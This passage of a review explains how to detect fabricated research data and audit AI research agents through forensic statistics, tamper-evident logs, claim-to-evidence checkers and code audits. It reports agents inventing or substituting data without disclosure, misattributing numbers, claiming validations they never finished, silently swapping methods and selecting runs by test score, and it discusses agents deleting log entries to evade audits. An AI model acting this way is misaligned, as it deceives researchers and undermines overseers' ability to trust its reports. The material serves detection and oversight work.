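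The researchers then used what they had learned to produce 12 refined datasets. These failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed as authentic. The failure rate fell by 29.3 percentage points, which the abstract incorrectly describes as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication. The number of failed checks fell by 86%. If all 304 checks had been significance tests at the 5% level, genuine data would have failed about 15 of them by chance. The comparison is rough because some were simple checks of logic, which real data should nearly always pass, but it suggests that the checks had little left to detect. The same team chose the checks and refined the data against them, and a check they hadn't thought of might have caught the four datasets that passed.

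Clinical researchers have also asked models to invent patients for legitimate reasons, such as testing software without breaching anyone's privacy. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o invent 6,166 surgical patients. With only a description of each column, the model produced crude data in which half the patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real patients at a hospital in Seoul. When the researchers supplied the real averages and proportions, 12 of the 13 columns showed no significant difference from the real data, although one of those 12 was the case number.

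The exception was body mass index (BMI), which GPT-4o calculated from each patient's height and weight. BMI is weight divided by height squared, so its average depends on whether taller patients are also heavier. If height and weight were unrelated, the averages and spreads in this dataset would imply an average BMI of about 23.6, which is what the invented patients had. The real average was 23.3, which implies a correlation between height and weight of about 0.5. The missing correlation can therefore be detected from the summary table alone, but only with thousands of patients, because the difference is so small.

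Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (September 2026), Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues gave three models the averages, spreads and ranges of 12 variables from 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures. They asked each model to invent 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships between the variables, but didn't supply any correlations.

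| Correlation | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Days until surgery and days until rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Independence score at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Many of these links are too strong. A model seems to reproduce the link between early surgery and early rehabilitation, but not how loose that link is in a real hospital. In Claude's data, the other variables explained 63% of the variation in patients' independence at discharge, compared with 26% in the real data. Claude's 1,000 records also included 24 in which the patient received more rehabilitation than could plausibly fit into the stay.

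Gemini's averages have the opposite fault, because they match their targets too closely. A fresh sample of 1,000 real patients would typically miss each target average by about 0.03 standard deviations. Claude's data missed by 0.027 on average, close to what chance would produce, but Gemini's missed by only 0.001. This resembles the human mistake of making groups too alike, and it could expose someone who invents a replication by aiming at the original study's averages. Each model made only one dataset, so the differences between the three may not appear again in new datasets. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had run code in the background.

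Wjst is suspicious of complete data. In the hospital database that Momosaki and colleagues used, nearly half of the otherwise eligible records lacked at least one value. So a large clinical dataset with no gaps is odd, unless the researchers removed the incomplete records, as Momosaki and colleagues did.

### Fakes that start from real data

A fabricator with access to real data can work from that data instead of from averages. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, took 100 real tumour samples, each with measurements of 17,156 genes, and made 50 false samples by each of three methods. The first method drew a random value from each gene's range. The second, resampling, picked each gene's value from the real values for that gene. The third, imputation, started with a real sample, repeatedly deleted a tenth of it and had a program predict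 the missing values from the other samples, until no original value remained.

Two genes that sit next to each other had a correlation of 1.0 in the real samples. Random drawing and resampling removed this correlation because they treated every gene separately, while imputation kept it at 0.97. For two genes farther apart, the correlation was 0.27 in the real samples and 0.32 in the imputed data. A correlation check on these pairs would expose the random and resampled data but not the imputed data.

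Bradshaw and Payne trained five kinds of classifier on a mixture of real and false samples, then tested them on 50 new real samples and 25 new false ones. A classifier that called every sample real would be 67% accurate on this test.

| Input to the classifiers | Random values | Resampled values | Imputed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene measurements | 72–98% | 58–74% | 66–100% |
| Frequencies of the first two decimal digits | 97–100% | 85–99% | 96–100% |

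The classifiers hardly detected resampling when given the gene measurements. They did much better with digit frequencies, which is surprising because every resampled value is a real measurement. A likely reason is that neighbouring genes in a tumour often have nearly the same value, so each real sample has its own uneven mix of digits. A resampled tumour combines values from many patients, so its mix of digits is close to the average. Consistent with this, Bradshaw and Payne noticed that digit frequencies varied more between real samples than between false ones.

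So a digit test can work on data that no person typed, as long as it is trained on examples of the real data. The classifiers were also trained on false samples made by the same method as the ones in the test, which is another advantage an investigator would lack. Bradshaw and Payne wanted to try the classifiers on papers retracted for fraud but couldn't get enough usable data.

### Measurements that fit the equation too well

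Physical instruments also leave traces in the data they record. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared readings from a short-circuited electrical circuit with data that a GPT-5.2 model made up by writing a simulation script. In one version the model had only the circuit's basic voltages and currents, and in another it had the full experimental procedure.

One check compared the resistance column with voltage divided by current. In the invented data, the two typically differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, which is only computer rounding error. In the experimental data, they differed by 0.006 ohm. Kimuya and colleagues regard the exact agreement as physically impossible, because real readings of voltage and current each contain their own noise.

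Perfect agreement between columns is suspicious only when a separate instrument measured each quantity, so an investigator first has to find out which columns are measurements. The power column in the real file also equals voltage times current exactly, presumably because a program calculated it from the readings. A resistance column calculated from the same readings would have been exact too.

The order of the readings is better evidence. A real sensor drifts, so each reading tends to resemble the one before it. In the experiment, successive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47. In the data from the model given only the basic details, the correlation was 0.05, because the script added independent noise to each reading. The voltages were also wrong, at 2.5 volts when the real circuit settled at 0.9. Given the full procedure, the model produced voltages that were too low, at 0.05 volts.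 A reader can't count on spotting wrong voltages like these in a new experiment, where nobody knows the right value in advance.

All this comes from one circuit and one family of models, and much of the research AI agents do involves no instruments. A real simulation may follow its equations exactly and contain no noise, like the ready-made decay curves in *PRBench*. In most machine-learning research, the closest thing to noise is the variation between training runs with different seeds. Someone with results from repeated runs of a similar model can check whether the reported variation is realistic.

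### Real numbers in the wrong place

Tests of how data are distributed can't detect when an agent reports a real result under the wrong label. The digits come from a real calculation, the noise is real, and if the agent mislabeled a whole dataset, the relationships between its variables are real too.

Checks on summary statistics occasionally catch such a mistake. Suppose a paper gives 5.18 as the average mood of a group of 25 people, but the figure really belongs to another group, of 28. If everyone answered in whole numbers, the nearest possible averages for 25 people are 5.16 and 5.20, so GRIM flags the number. If both groups had 28 people, the number would pass. A duplicate search can also help when a script has loaded the same results file for two conditions, since the two sets of raw data will be identical.

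These tests are no better at exposing a paper that reports only the best of many runs, or one that claims work never done.

### Whether a trace always remains

Kimuya and colleagues argue that the traces are unavoidable. They say a language model learns patterns in text and has no working model of the process that produces measurements, so better prompting can't make it generate valid data for a truly new experiment. The studies of invented patients offer some support. A real process creates relationships among all the variables it affects, including those the fabricator never thought about. Twelve variables form 66 pairs and 40 form 780, and a convincing fake has to get every important pair right.

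An investigator who checks 780 pairs at a 5% threshold, however, will find that about 39 look wrong by chance, even in honest data. The claim about language models is also broader than the evidence. In the circuit experiment, one model wrote two poor simulations. That doesn't rule out a model writing a good one, and engineers routinely write realistic simulations of sensors.

The opposing argument is that publishing any test helps fabricators learn to pass it. Taloni, Coco and colleagues went from 103 failed checks to 14 by learning from the first set of results. Bradshaw and Payne worried about this and said they would not have released their method as a ready-made tool. They were reassured that anyone with enough time and talent to adapt their code could produce real research instead. That is less reassuring when the fabricator is an AI agent, which can write and run such code with little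 effort. A detector can also lose effectiveness when no one is trying to evade it, as *TAB-AUDIT* did when a newer model wrote the papers.

Both arguments can be right. Invented measurements probably differ from real ones in some way, but the difference is useful only to someone who knows what to compare them with. An investigator with unpublished data from the same instrument or hospital is well placed to detect fabrication, because a fabricator can't deliberately match data they have never seen. A reader who has only the published tests should not be much reassured when a dataset passes them. Keeping the tests secret would help for a while, but would also make false alarms harder for honest researchers to challenge.

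### Data that nobody asked an agent to invent

In nearly all these studies, the researchers asked a model for false data. An AI research agent that fabricates data usually does so without being asked, after a download or a calculation has failed. *TAB-AUDIT* comes closest to this situation, since its prompt asked for a complete paper with results, even though no experiment had been run. None of the studies ran forensic tests on data that an agent had made up during a real project.

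Data that an agent invents to get past an error may be easier to catch than the refined datasets, because the agent has no obvious reason to account for weekend visits or correlations. The data would probably resemble the 12 plain datasets, which failed a third of their checks. This could change if developers trained agents against forensic tests, because an agent could then learn to pass them without anyone asking it to.

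Unrequested fabrication can also be harder to detect because it may fill only a gap. Suppose the agent in the mobility example has real scores for 180 of the 200 patients and draws the other 20 at random, with the right averages and spreads. The correlation then falls from 0.6 to about 0.54, well within the range that 200 real patients would produce. The last digits are evenly distributed and the averages are correct, so tests of these wouldn't reveal that a tenth of the patients are invented. But the script that generated them, in the agent's working directory, may still contain the line that calls the random-number generator.

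## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A reader who has the agent's working directory may be able to check a number against the file it came from, rather than judge whether it looks plausible. Often, though, the file is missing or nobody can tell which one it was. Human researchers have this problem too. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) examined a materials laboratory's notebook, which held both raw instrument files and the numbers people had taken from them. For six studies, they re-read the files with the notebook's own software and compared the output with the 26 values people had typed in. Thirteen matched, four differed, and the software didn't extract the other nine quantities from any of the files.

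In one mismatch, a coating's hardness was 14.1 gigapascals in the notebook and 8.97 in the file. Somebody might have replaced the file, updated the software or selected different measurement points. The notebook contained nothing that would show which.

### What to keep

Some of the records have to exist before the first experiment. A dated plan that states the comparison, the metric and the number of runs lets a reader tell a planned result from one that the agent picked out afterwards. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* for registering such plans when AI agents are the subjects of behavioural experiments. In these experiments, a researcher can easily change the model or the wording of the prompt until the study gives the desired answer, and readers will rarely notice. An agent that does research can rerun its own experiments just as easily.

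The project also needs to record the exact version of the code, its settings and the random seed, because nobody can repeat a run without them. It should keep every run, including the ones that crashed. *XScientist* (2026) describes a format for doing this and explains that nobody can tell from the last successful experiment alone whether the agent changed the metric midway or silently dropped a baseline that failed.

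Old runs can also show where a wrong number came from. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) reran programs that several research agents had submitted and compared the scores with those in the agents' papers. One paper by AI Scientist v2 reported 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The researchers found 25.39 in the results of a side experiment, in which the agent had removed one part of the method to see what difference it made. Four of the system's seven wrong scores came about this way. In at least one of them, the paper's figure was worse than the true one, so the agent wasn't always choosing the most flattering number.

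Result files should stay exactly as the script or instrument wrote them, with any cleaning done on a copy. *Data-NoMAD* (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025) presents a tool that computes a digital fingerprint of each column of a survey when a researcher first downloads it. Anyone can later use the fingerprints to check whether columns in the published dataset were added, deleted or altered. Because each column has its own fingerprint, researchers can remove columns that identify people and the rest can still be checked. If someone had fingerprinted the insurer's mileage file in the honesty study when the insurer handed it over, we would now know whether the data were already false.

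Finally, each claim needs a link to its evidence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as a separate record, with the file it relies on, the value taken from that file, and the result of any check. Suppose a draft claims an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points for a new method, but the logged results show less. A reviewer can list all the claims marked "unsupported", find this one and trace it to the draft where it first appeared. If the agent then corrects the claim, the old version stays in the log. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) adds a note to each claim on what result would refute it.

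Meng and colleagues built an agent that makes these links as it writes. To every sentence that contains a number, it adds a tag pointing to a line of its experiment log. A program checked 639 numbers against the tagged lines and passed 627. But the program allowed a difference of 5%, so a reported accuracy of 94% would pass if the log had 90%. It also compared only the numbers, so a tag pointing to the wrong experiment would pass if the values happened to match.

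A link to the raw file may not be enough to trace a number. Penkov and Shen describe a coating whose measured thickness ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres, depending on which two rectangles of the surface map someone compared. Their redesigned notebook therefore stores each value with the selection, the source file and the version of the software that read the file. In two trial studies, AI agents used the notebook to record 46 values. An independent script recovered 44 almost exactly from the raw files and came within about 10% on the other two.

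Snapshots of the whole project let researchers undo a mistake as well as find it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's agent had used test data while developing a model. The team found the round in which this happened, restored an earlier snapshot, closed off the test data and repeated the affected work. In a separate study, people who could question an AI auditor with access to the full record reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. The first group had both the records and the AI's help, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

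### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent can usually change anything in its own working directory. It may overwrite a result file to match the paper, or delete a failed run while tidying up. Either would destroy evidence, even if the agent didn't mean to deceive anyone. A separate program that the agent can't alter should therefore record the runs, and some trace of each record should go to another computer immediately.

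A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who received the hash on Monday can therefore check on Friday that the file is unchanged, even if they hadn't seen its contents on Monday. Penkov and Shen's notebook uses MD5, an older function for which people can construct two files with the same hash, so it protects better against accidental changes than against forgery.

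In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an agent's log lists 50 runs and the agent deletes run 7, which failed. Entry 8 still contains the hash of entry 7, which doesn't match entry 6, now the entry before it. The agent could fix the mismatch by recalculating entries 8 to 50, which takes a fraction of a second. But this would change the hash of entry 50, and anyone outside who holds the original hash would notice.

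The method depends on that outside copy. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, if an organisation keeps the log on its own systems, everyone else still has to trust the organisation. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, which long predates AI agents. A public log of website security certificates now uses a similar structure across the internet.

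*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups an agent's actions into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. In tests, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. Recording an action takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions costs $2.30, so cost is no reason to go without such a log. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties can't agree on whom to trust. Within one organisation, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

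*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) applies the same idea to the numbers in a paper. Its tool, K-Veritas, starts the researcher's script, hashes the source files before and after, captures everything the script prints, and measures processor and memory use every second. It then sends a hash of the whole session to an outside service, which signs it with a secret key the researcher never has. The service also registers every run when it ends, even if it crashed, so the final report shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. This would expose an agent that reported the best of 30 runs as its only one.

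However, the count includes only runs started through the tool. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that agent logs in general have this limit, because a step that happens outside the monitored software leaves no record. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise a complete log. K-Veritas has a mode for agents that logs each action before allowing it, so no action of the kinds it covers goes unrecorded. An operator can also give the agent no other way to run code, which is hard to do with a human researcher, who can use another computer.

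### What a valid signature leaves open

A hash with a trusted date shows that a file existed in its present form by that date, and a signature shows who vouched for it. Neither shows how the contents were produced. If an agent draws 200 patients' scores from a random-number generator and saves them, the file can still get a valid signature. The record is still useful, because it ties the file to the code that was running, including the call to the generator. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that verifying the numbers doesn't fix a badly designed experiment.

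Measurements of computer activity can expose a crude fake. One public K-Veritas record shows a small language model training for 2 hours and 23 minutes, with the graphics processor (GPU) reaching 99% of its capacity. Another covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds and, according to its report, involved too little activity to judge. If a paper claimed days of training but came with a record like the second, something would be wrong.

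Keita and Homan argue that anyone who runs a demanding computation just to print numbers they chose themselves has done most of the work of real research. This seems doubtful for an AI agent, which can keep a GPU busy with a loop of a few lines. An intruder who controls the operating system can also feed the recorder false readings. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that once somebody has taken over the computer, the log protects only earlier entries, so it helps to publish hashes often.

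Laboratory work needs evidence from outside the agent's computer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a command to dispense 100 microlitres of liquid, where a reading from a balance or flow sensor would be better evidence that the liquid moved. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose that every measurement should come with its units, uncertainty, calibration, exact settings, time and the version of the instrument's internal software, all under a digital signature. An agent without the signing key could then not pass off an invented reading as the instrument's. An instrument whose calibration had expired would not run the job.

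This is only a design so far, and a signature wouldn't rule out every false reading. Zhu and colleagues point out that an instrument's control software can misreport the instrument's state if somebody tampers with it. The protocol tracks samples as they move between instruments but doesn't physically control them, so a correctly signed measurement may belong to the wrong sample.

### Matching numbers to files after the fact

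Most agents don't yet keep such links, so a checker has to work out afterwards where each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this for the working directories released with *Into the Unknown*. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model and has four steps.

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. Whole numbers are mostly counts and years, so it skips them. It also saves the words around each number, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
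2. It searches the result files and logs for values that round to the reported number. The paper's own text, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence, because an agent can write a number there without running anything.
3. It scores how well the label of each matching value fits the words around the number in the paper. Long lists of raw data don't take part, since a summary figure rarely comes from one.
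4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper didn't report. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.

The score in the third step depends on how many words the two descriptions share:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both descriptions × words in the paper's description)

If the paper's description has six words, the file's label has five and they share three, there are eight distinct words and the score is 3/√(8 × 6), or 0.43. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all its decoys.

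One paper reported the entropy of half a chain of particles as 0.8749 bits. Two values in the agent's files round to this number, and the better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38. The program certified the reported number because none of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high.

The other example is the sensor encoder's 0.1000, the misattributed number mentioned earlier. The best of its 24 matches in the files was a training-run setting that scored 0.11. The program didn't certify the number, and the people who checked it by hand agreed that it came from the wrong place. But the score was only just below the cut-off, and a slightly different label could have led the program to certify it.

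### How well the checker works

To test the program, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, without seeing its verdicts. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the agent's files under another description.

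Some of these mistakes would badly mislead a reader. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that was the baseline's score. Another presented the result of a single seed as an average over three seeds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major failure in these papers and that only a minority of the numbers have no source. But finding a number in the files is weaker evidence of misattribution than it seems. The researchers also added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers and searched the files for the results. Of these deliberately wrong values, 88% matched something. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 might therefore have matched by coincidence, which is how many the annotators found in the files. One labelled case looks very much like a coincidence. The paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for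 the cost of a quantum circuit, and the match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

There is still good reason to think many of the 47 are real misattributions. The researchers report only a few matches with unrelated lines, and the fidelity figure is hard to explain by chance. When the search leaves out long lists of raw data, it still finds 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers (91%), compared with 72% of the deliberately wrong ones. However, "four in five" is best read as an upper estimate.

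Searching for a value alone is a poor check, because it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. The table compares this method with the program and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same passages and candidate sources as the annotators.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
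| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | About 150 | 19 |

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. However, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Annotators could trace 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified. The checker missed some of these because the sentence contained so many numbers that its wording matched none of them well, and others because a vaguely labelled log line scored higher than the true source.

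The language model found nearly twice as many traceable numbers as the checker but accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones. Its approvals were not much less reliable, because it approved far more numbers overall. On the 129 numbers that nobody had used for tuning, 89% of each method's approvals were correct. However, the model accepted more than a third of the unsupported numbers. When both methods approved a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest running the checker first, then using the model to sort the remaining numbers for a person to review.

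They also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5's figure was 14%, although it had passed 90% of the benchmark's integrity questions. Only two or three of those questions per paper are about whether numbers are traceable, so the judge may have checked mainly the headline results.

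These percentages are not a ranking of honesty. On average, the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, so that agent's files must have been unusually easy to match, perhaps because they had clearer labels. That figure also comes from only four papers. Agents could make checking much easier by giving results descriptive names and using a script to copy the results into the paper, which would also prevent many of the misattributions.

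### When no source turns up

A value that the agent computed but never saved looks the same as one it made up. Of the six labelled numbers with no source, some came from earlier publications, and the agent had apparently worked out others while writing. The files alone don't show that any of the six was invented.

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a missing record and a contradiction as separate findings. They checked whether claims by four research systems agreed with the cited sources, the code and the experiments. In 344 checks on three of the systems, they found 14 contradictions, but half the checks (172) had too little evidence to decide. In 362 checks on the fourth system, which they had built themselves to keep better records, they found three contradictions and 26 undecided cases. Counting every undecided case as false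 would have made the first three systems look far more dishonest than the evidence shows.

*RIDAR* (2026), a system for auditing research agents, applies a stricter rule. It classifies work described in a paper as fabricated if there is no execution record of it at all. This is reasonable when a separate program recorded everything the agent did, because work that really happened would have left a trace. If the agent chose what to save, the rule would also classify honest but poorly recorded work as fabricated.

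When a reported number isn't linked to a run, it makes sense to ask which script, run and seed produced it. The answer should be a file or command that someone else can run, because an agent asked to explain a number may make up an explanation. If running the script gives the same value, the only fault was in the record-keeping. If there is no such script, and a complete log shows that the agent never ran one, the number was very probably invented.

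## Auditing the agent's code, logs and written reasoning

A number can have a clear source in the agent's files and still be false, because the script that wrote the file may have fabricated it. The claim-to-evidence checker would certify such a number if its label matched. To find out how the number got there, someone has to read the code, the execution log and the transcript. A long project can leave tens of thousands of lines of code, so it makes sense to start with comparisons that have a definite answer and leave the agent's explanations until last.

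### Comparing the paper's method with the code

The auditor first lists the paper's claims about its method: the dataset and its size, the model, the length of training, the number of repeats, the baselines and the metric. Each item should match a line in the code or a settings file, and the log should show that the line ran.

Most of the faults reported in *Into the Unknown* were mismatches of this sort. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's verdicts on 2,376 integrity questions. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched its code, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described a model term that the final simulation never applied.

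Working backwards from a result is often quicker. The auditor picks a figure, finds the script that drew it, then the file that script read, then the program that wrote the file. In the *PRBench* quantum simulation, this would have exposed the problem almost at once, because the plotting scripts never used the simulation. An auditor who began with the simulation code would first have had to understand a long and fairly convincing program.

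Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, automate the comparison for agents that reproduce published machine-learning papers. Before the agent writes any code, their system, ABE-Ralph, turns the original paper into a list of requirements. After the run, it makes three checks:

- Numbers: the method must still beat its baseline if it did so originally, and its score must be within a set margin of the published one.
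- Logic: the code and logs must fit the paper's hypothesis and experimental procedure.
- Structure: a program parses the code and checks that the required components are present and connected as they should be.

A shortcut can pass the first check. In one run, the agent had to build a system that retrieves documents and generates an answer from them. The generator didn't compile, so the agent replaced it with a search for exact text matches. The scores still matched, although nothing had been trained.

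ABE-Ralph got 93% of its 30 reproduction runs to execute, but only 13 of the 30 passed all three checks. The other 17 had 33 faults between them. In 16 runs, the agent stopped early while claiming a full validation. In six, it changed the experimental setup without saying so, and in five it replaced the core method with something trivial. The other six faults have little to do with fabrication. Four were experiments too small for the method's advantage to appear, and two were correct numbers saved under non-standard names. All these counts depend on the accuracy of ABE-Ralph's own checks.

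Yu and colleagues also switched off one check at a time. The system's overall score was 44.2 out of 100 with all three checks on. It fell by 0.7 points without the number check, 1.6 without the structure check and 5.5 without the logic check. This fits the lookup example, where nothing in the numbers looked wrong. But the score measures the general quality of the reproduction, so it doesn't show how many shortcuts each check caught. A structure check might have passed the *PRBench* simulation, which contained a warm-up stage and a sweep stage, because the fault was in what the sweep stage did.

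### Searching for typed-in values and random numbers

The next step is to search the code for results that no experiment produced. An auditor can start with the paper's main numbers. If a value such as 0.873 is hard-coded in a plotting script, it may still be genuine, since agents sometimes copy real results into scripts, but a log or result file should then contain it too.

Random stand-ins take more work to find, because honest code is full of random numbers. Programs use them to shuffle data, set a model's starting weights and estimate uncertainty. What matters is whether the random values reach a reported result. A common place for this to happen is the part of a script that handles errors. Suppose the agent in the earlier mobility example had written this:

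```
try:
    scores = load_scores("patients.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    scores = rng.normal(60, 10, size=200)
```

If the file is missing, the script draws 200 scores around an average of 60. It finishes without an error message, and later files contain ordinary averages computed from `scores`. Searching for words such as "synthetic", "dummy", "placeholder" and "fallback" finds many such lines, but this one contains none of those words. The auditor also has to search for the names of random-number functions and read every block that handles a missing file. A quick test is to rename the data file and run the script again. If it still produces results, they don't depend on the data.

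In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) came across substituted data while testing whether two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would train their models on the test data. To make sure no language model had seen the task before, they invented a puzzle in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They then reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set, so even a program that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean that something was wrong.

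Each system did 20 runs, and neither trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In those four runs and one other, it had either used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and the papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One of those papers reported 71% where the ceiling was 70%. The other reported 66% based on invented data, which looked normal and could be detected only from the code and logs. According to the logs, the data was substituted to speed up training or prototyping.

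In May 2026, Nihar Shah told a research-integrity conference in Vancouver that the two systems had made up results when experiments didn't go as expected, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Shah said this took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". The 2025 paper uses more cautious wording, describing undisclosed synthetic datasets, which Agent Laboratory seems to have used to save time. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems come with warnings that they need human oversight.

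### Counting the runs

The auditor then compares the runs in the execution log with those in the paper. Suppose an agent trains the same model 30 times with different seeds, and the accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 30 will typically be about 82%. A paper that reports only the best result overstates the method's accuracy by about two points, which in machine learning is often enough to claim an improvement.

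Some extra runs are not hidden results, because the agent was only checking that its code worked or the run crashed before producing a score. The relevant count is the number of finished runs that the agent could have reported. Comparing the log with the original plan also helps, and would have exposed the experiments missing from Claude Fable 5's "41/41" count.

If the agent did more runs than the paper mentions, the auditor needs to know how it chose between them. Researchers normally choose with a validation set and keep the test set for a single final measurement. If they choose by test score, the chosen run's score is partly due to luck.

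To examine how the two systems choose, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each. In every project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

Neither system did. With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the worst. After the reversal, it chose the same best candidate in only 31.5% of trials and the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49%. Agent Laboratory changed less. It chose the best candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and the worst in 10%, up from 1%. The systems make this selection before writing the paper, so a reader would see one experiment with a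 good test score and have no reason to suspect that there had been others.

The agents didn't always favor flattering results. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of cases, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 picked about equally from all difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best published score for each dataset. After that, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%. An auditor who finds a convenient choice in a paper can't assume that the agent made it to look good, because the agent may have just followed the order of a list.

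### Reading what the agent did after a failure

Few people have time to read a whole transcript. Agents often fabricate data after something goes wrong, so an auditor can search for crashes, timeouts, failed downloads and missing files, and read the steps that follow each one. The auditor is mainly checking whether the agent's fix changed the experiment.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which a program runs out of memory while processing images of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent can fix this by processing fewer images at a time, which changes the experiment little, or by shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which means that the paper no longer describes the experiment that ran. In either case, the log shows a crash followed by a successful run.

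A temporary substitute is often harmless. An agent may write that it will use random values until the real data arrive, and then replace them as planned. The auditor has to check that real data replaced the substitute before the final results were produced. A substitute can also be permanent, as with the dataset Agent Laboratory invented, where the reason recorded in the logs was speed. An auditor who reads the logs only around errors could miss a substitution made for speed, so the code search should come first.

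### How much the records help an automated auditor

A person could carry out these steps for one important paper, but not for hundreds. Luo and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of fault in the two systems' projects. They assembled 200 examples for each kind, half of which had the fault. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

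| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the records. Liu and colleagues report figures of 53.7% and 81.5% in a 2026 version of the study. More generally, AI reviewers that see only the paper often accept fabricated work.

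An accuracy of 74% is still too low to act on without further checks. If 10 of every 100 projects had a fault, an auditor with the error rates in the last row would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

The test also didn't cover concealment. Training on test data and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. To plant training on test data, they edited the code and changed the logs to match. The evidence was therefore always there for the auditor to find. An agent that deleted the relevant log entries would be harder to catch, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

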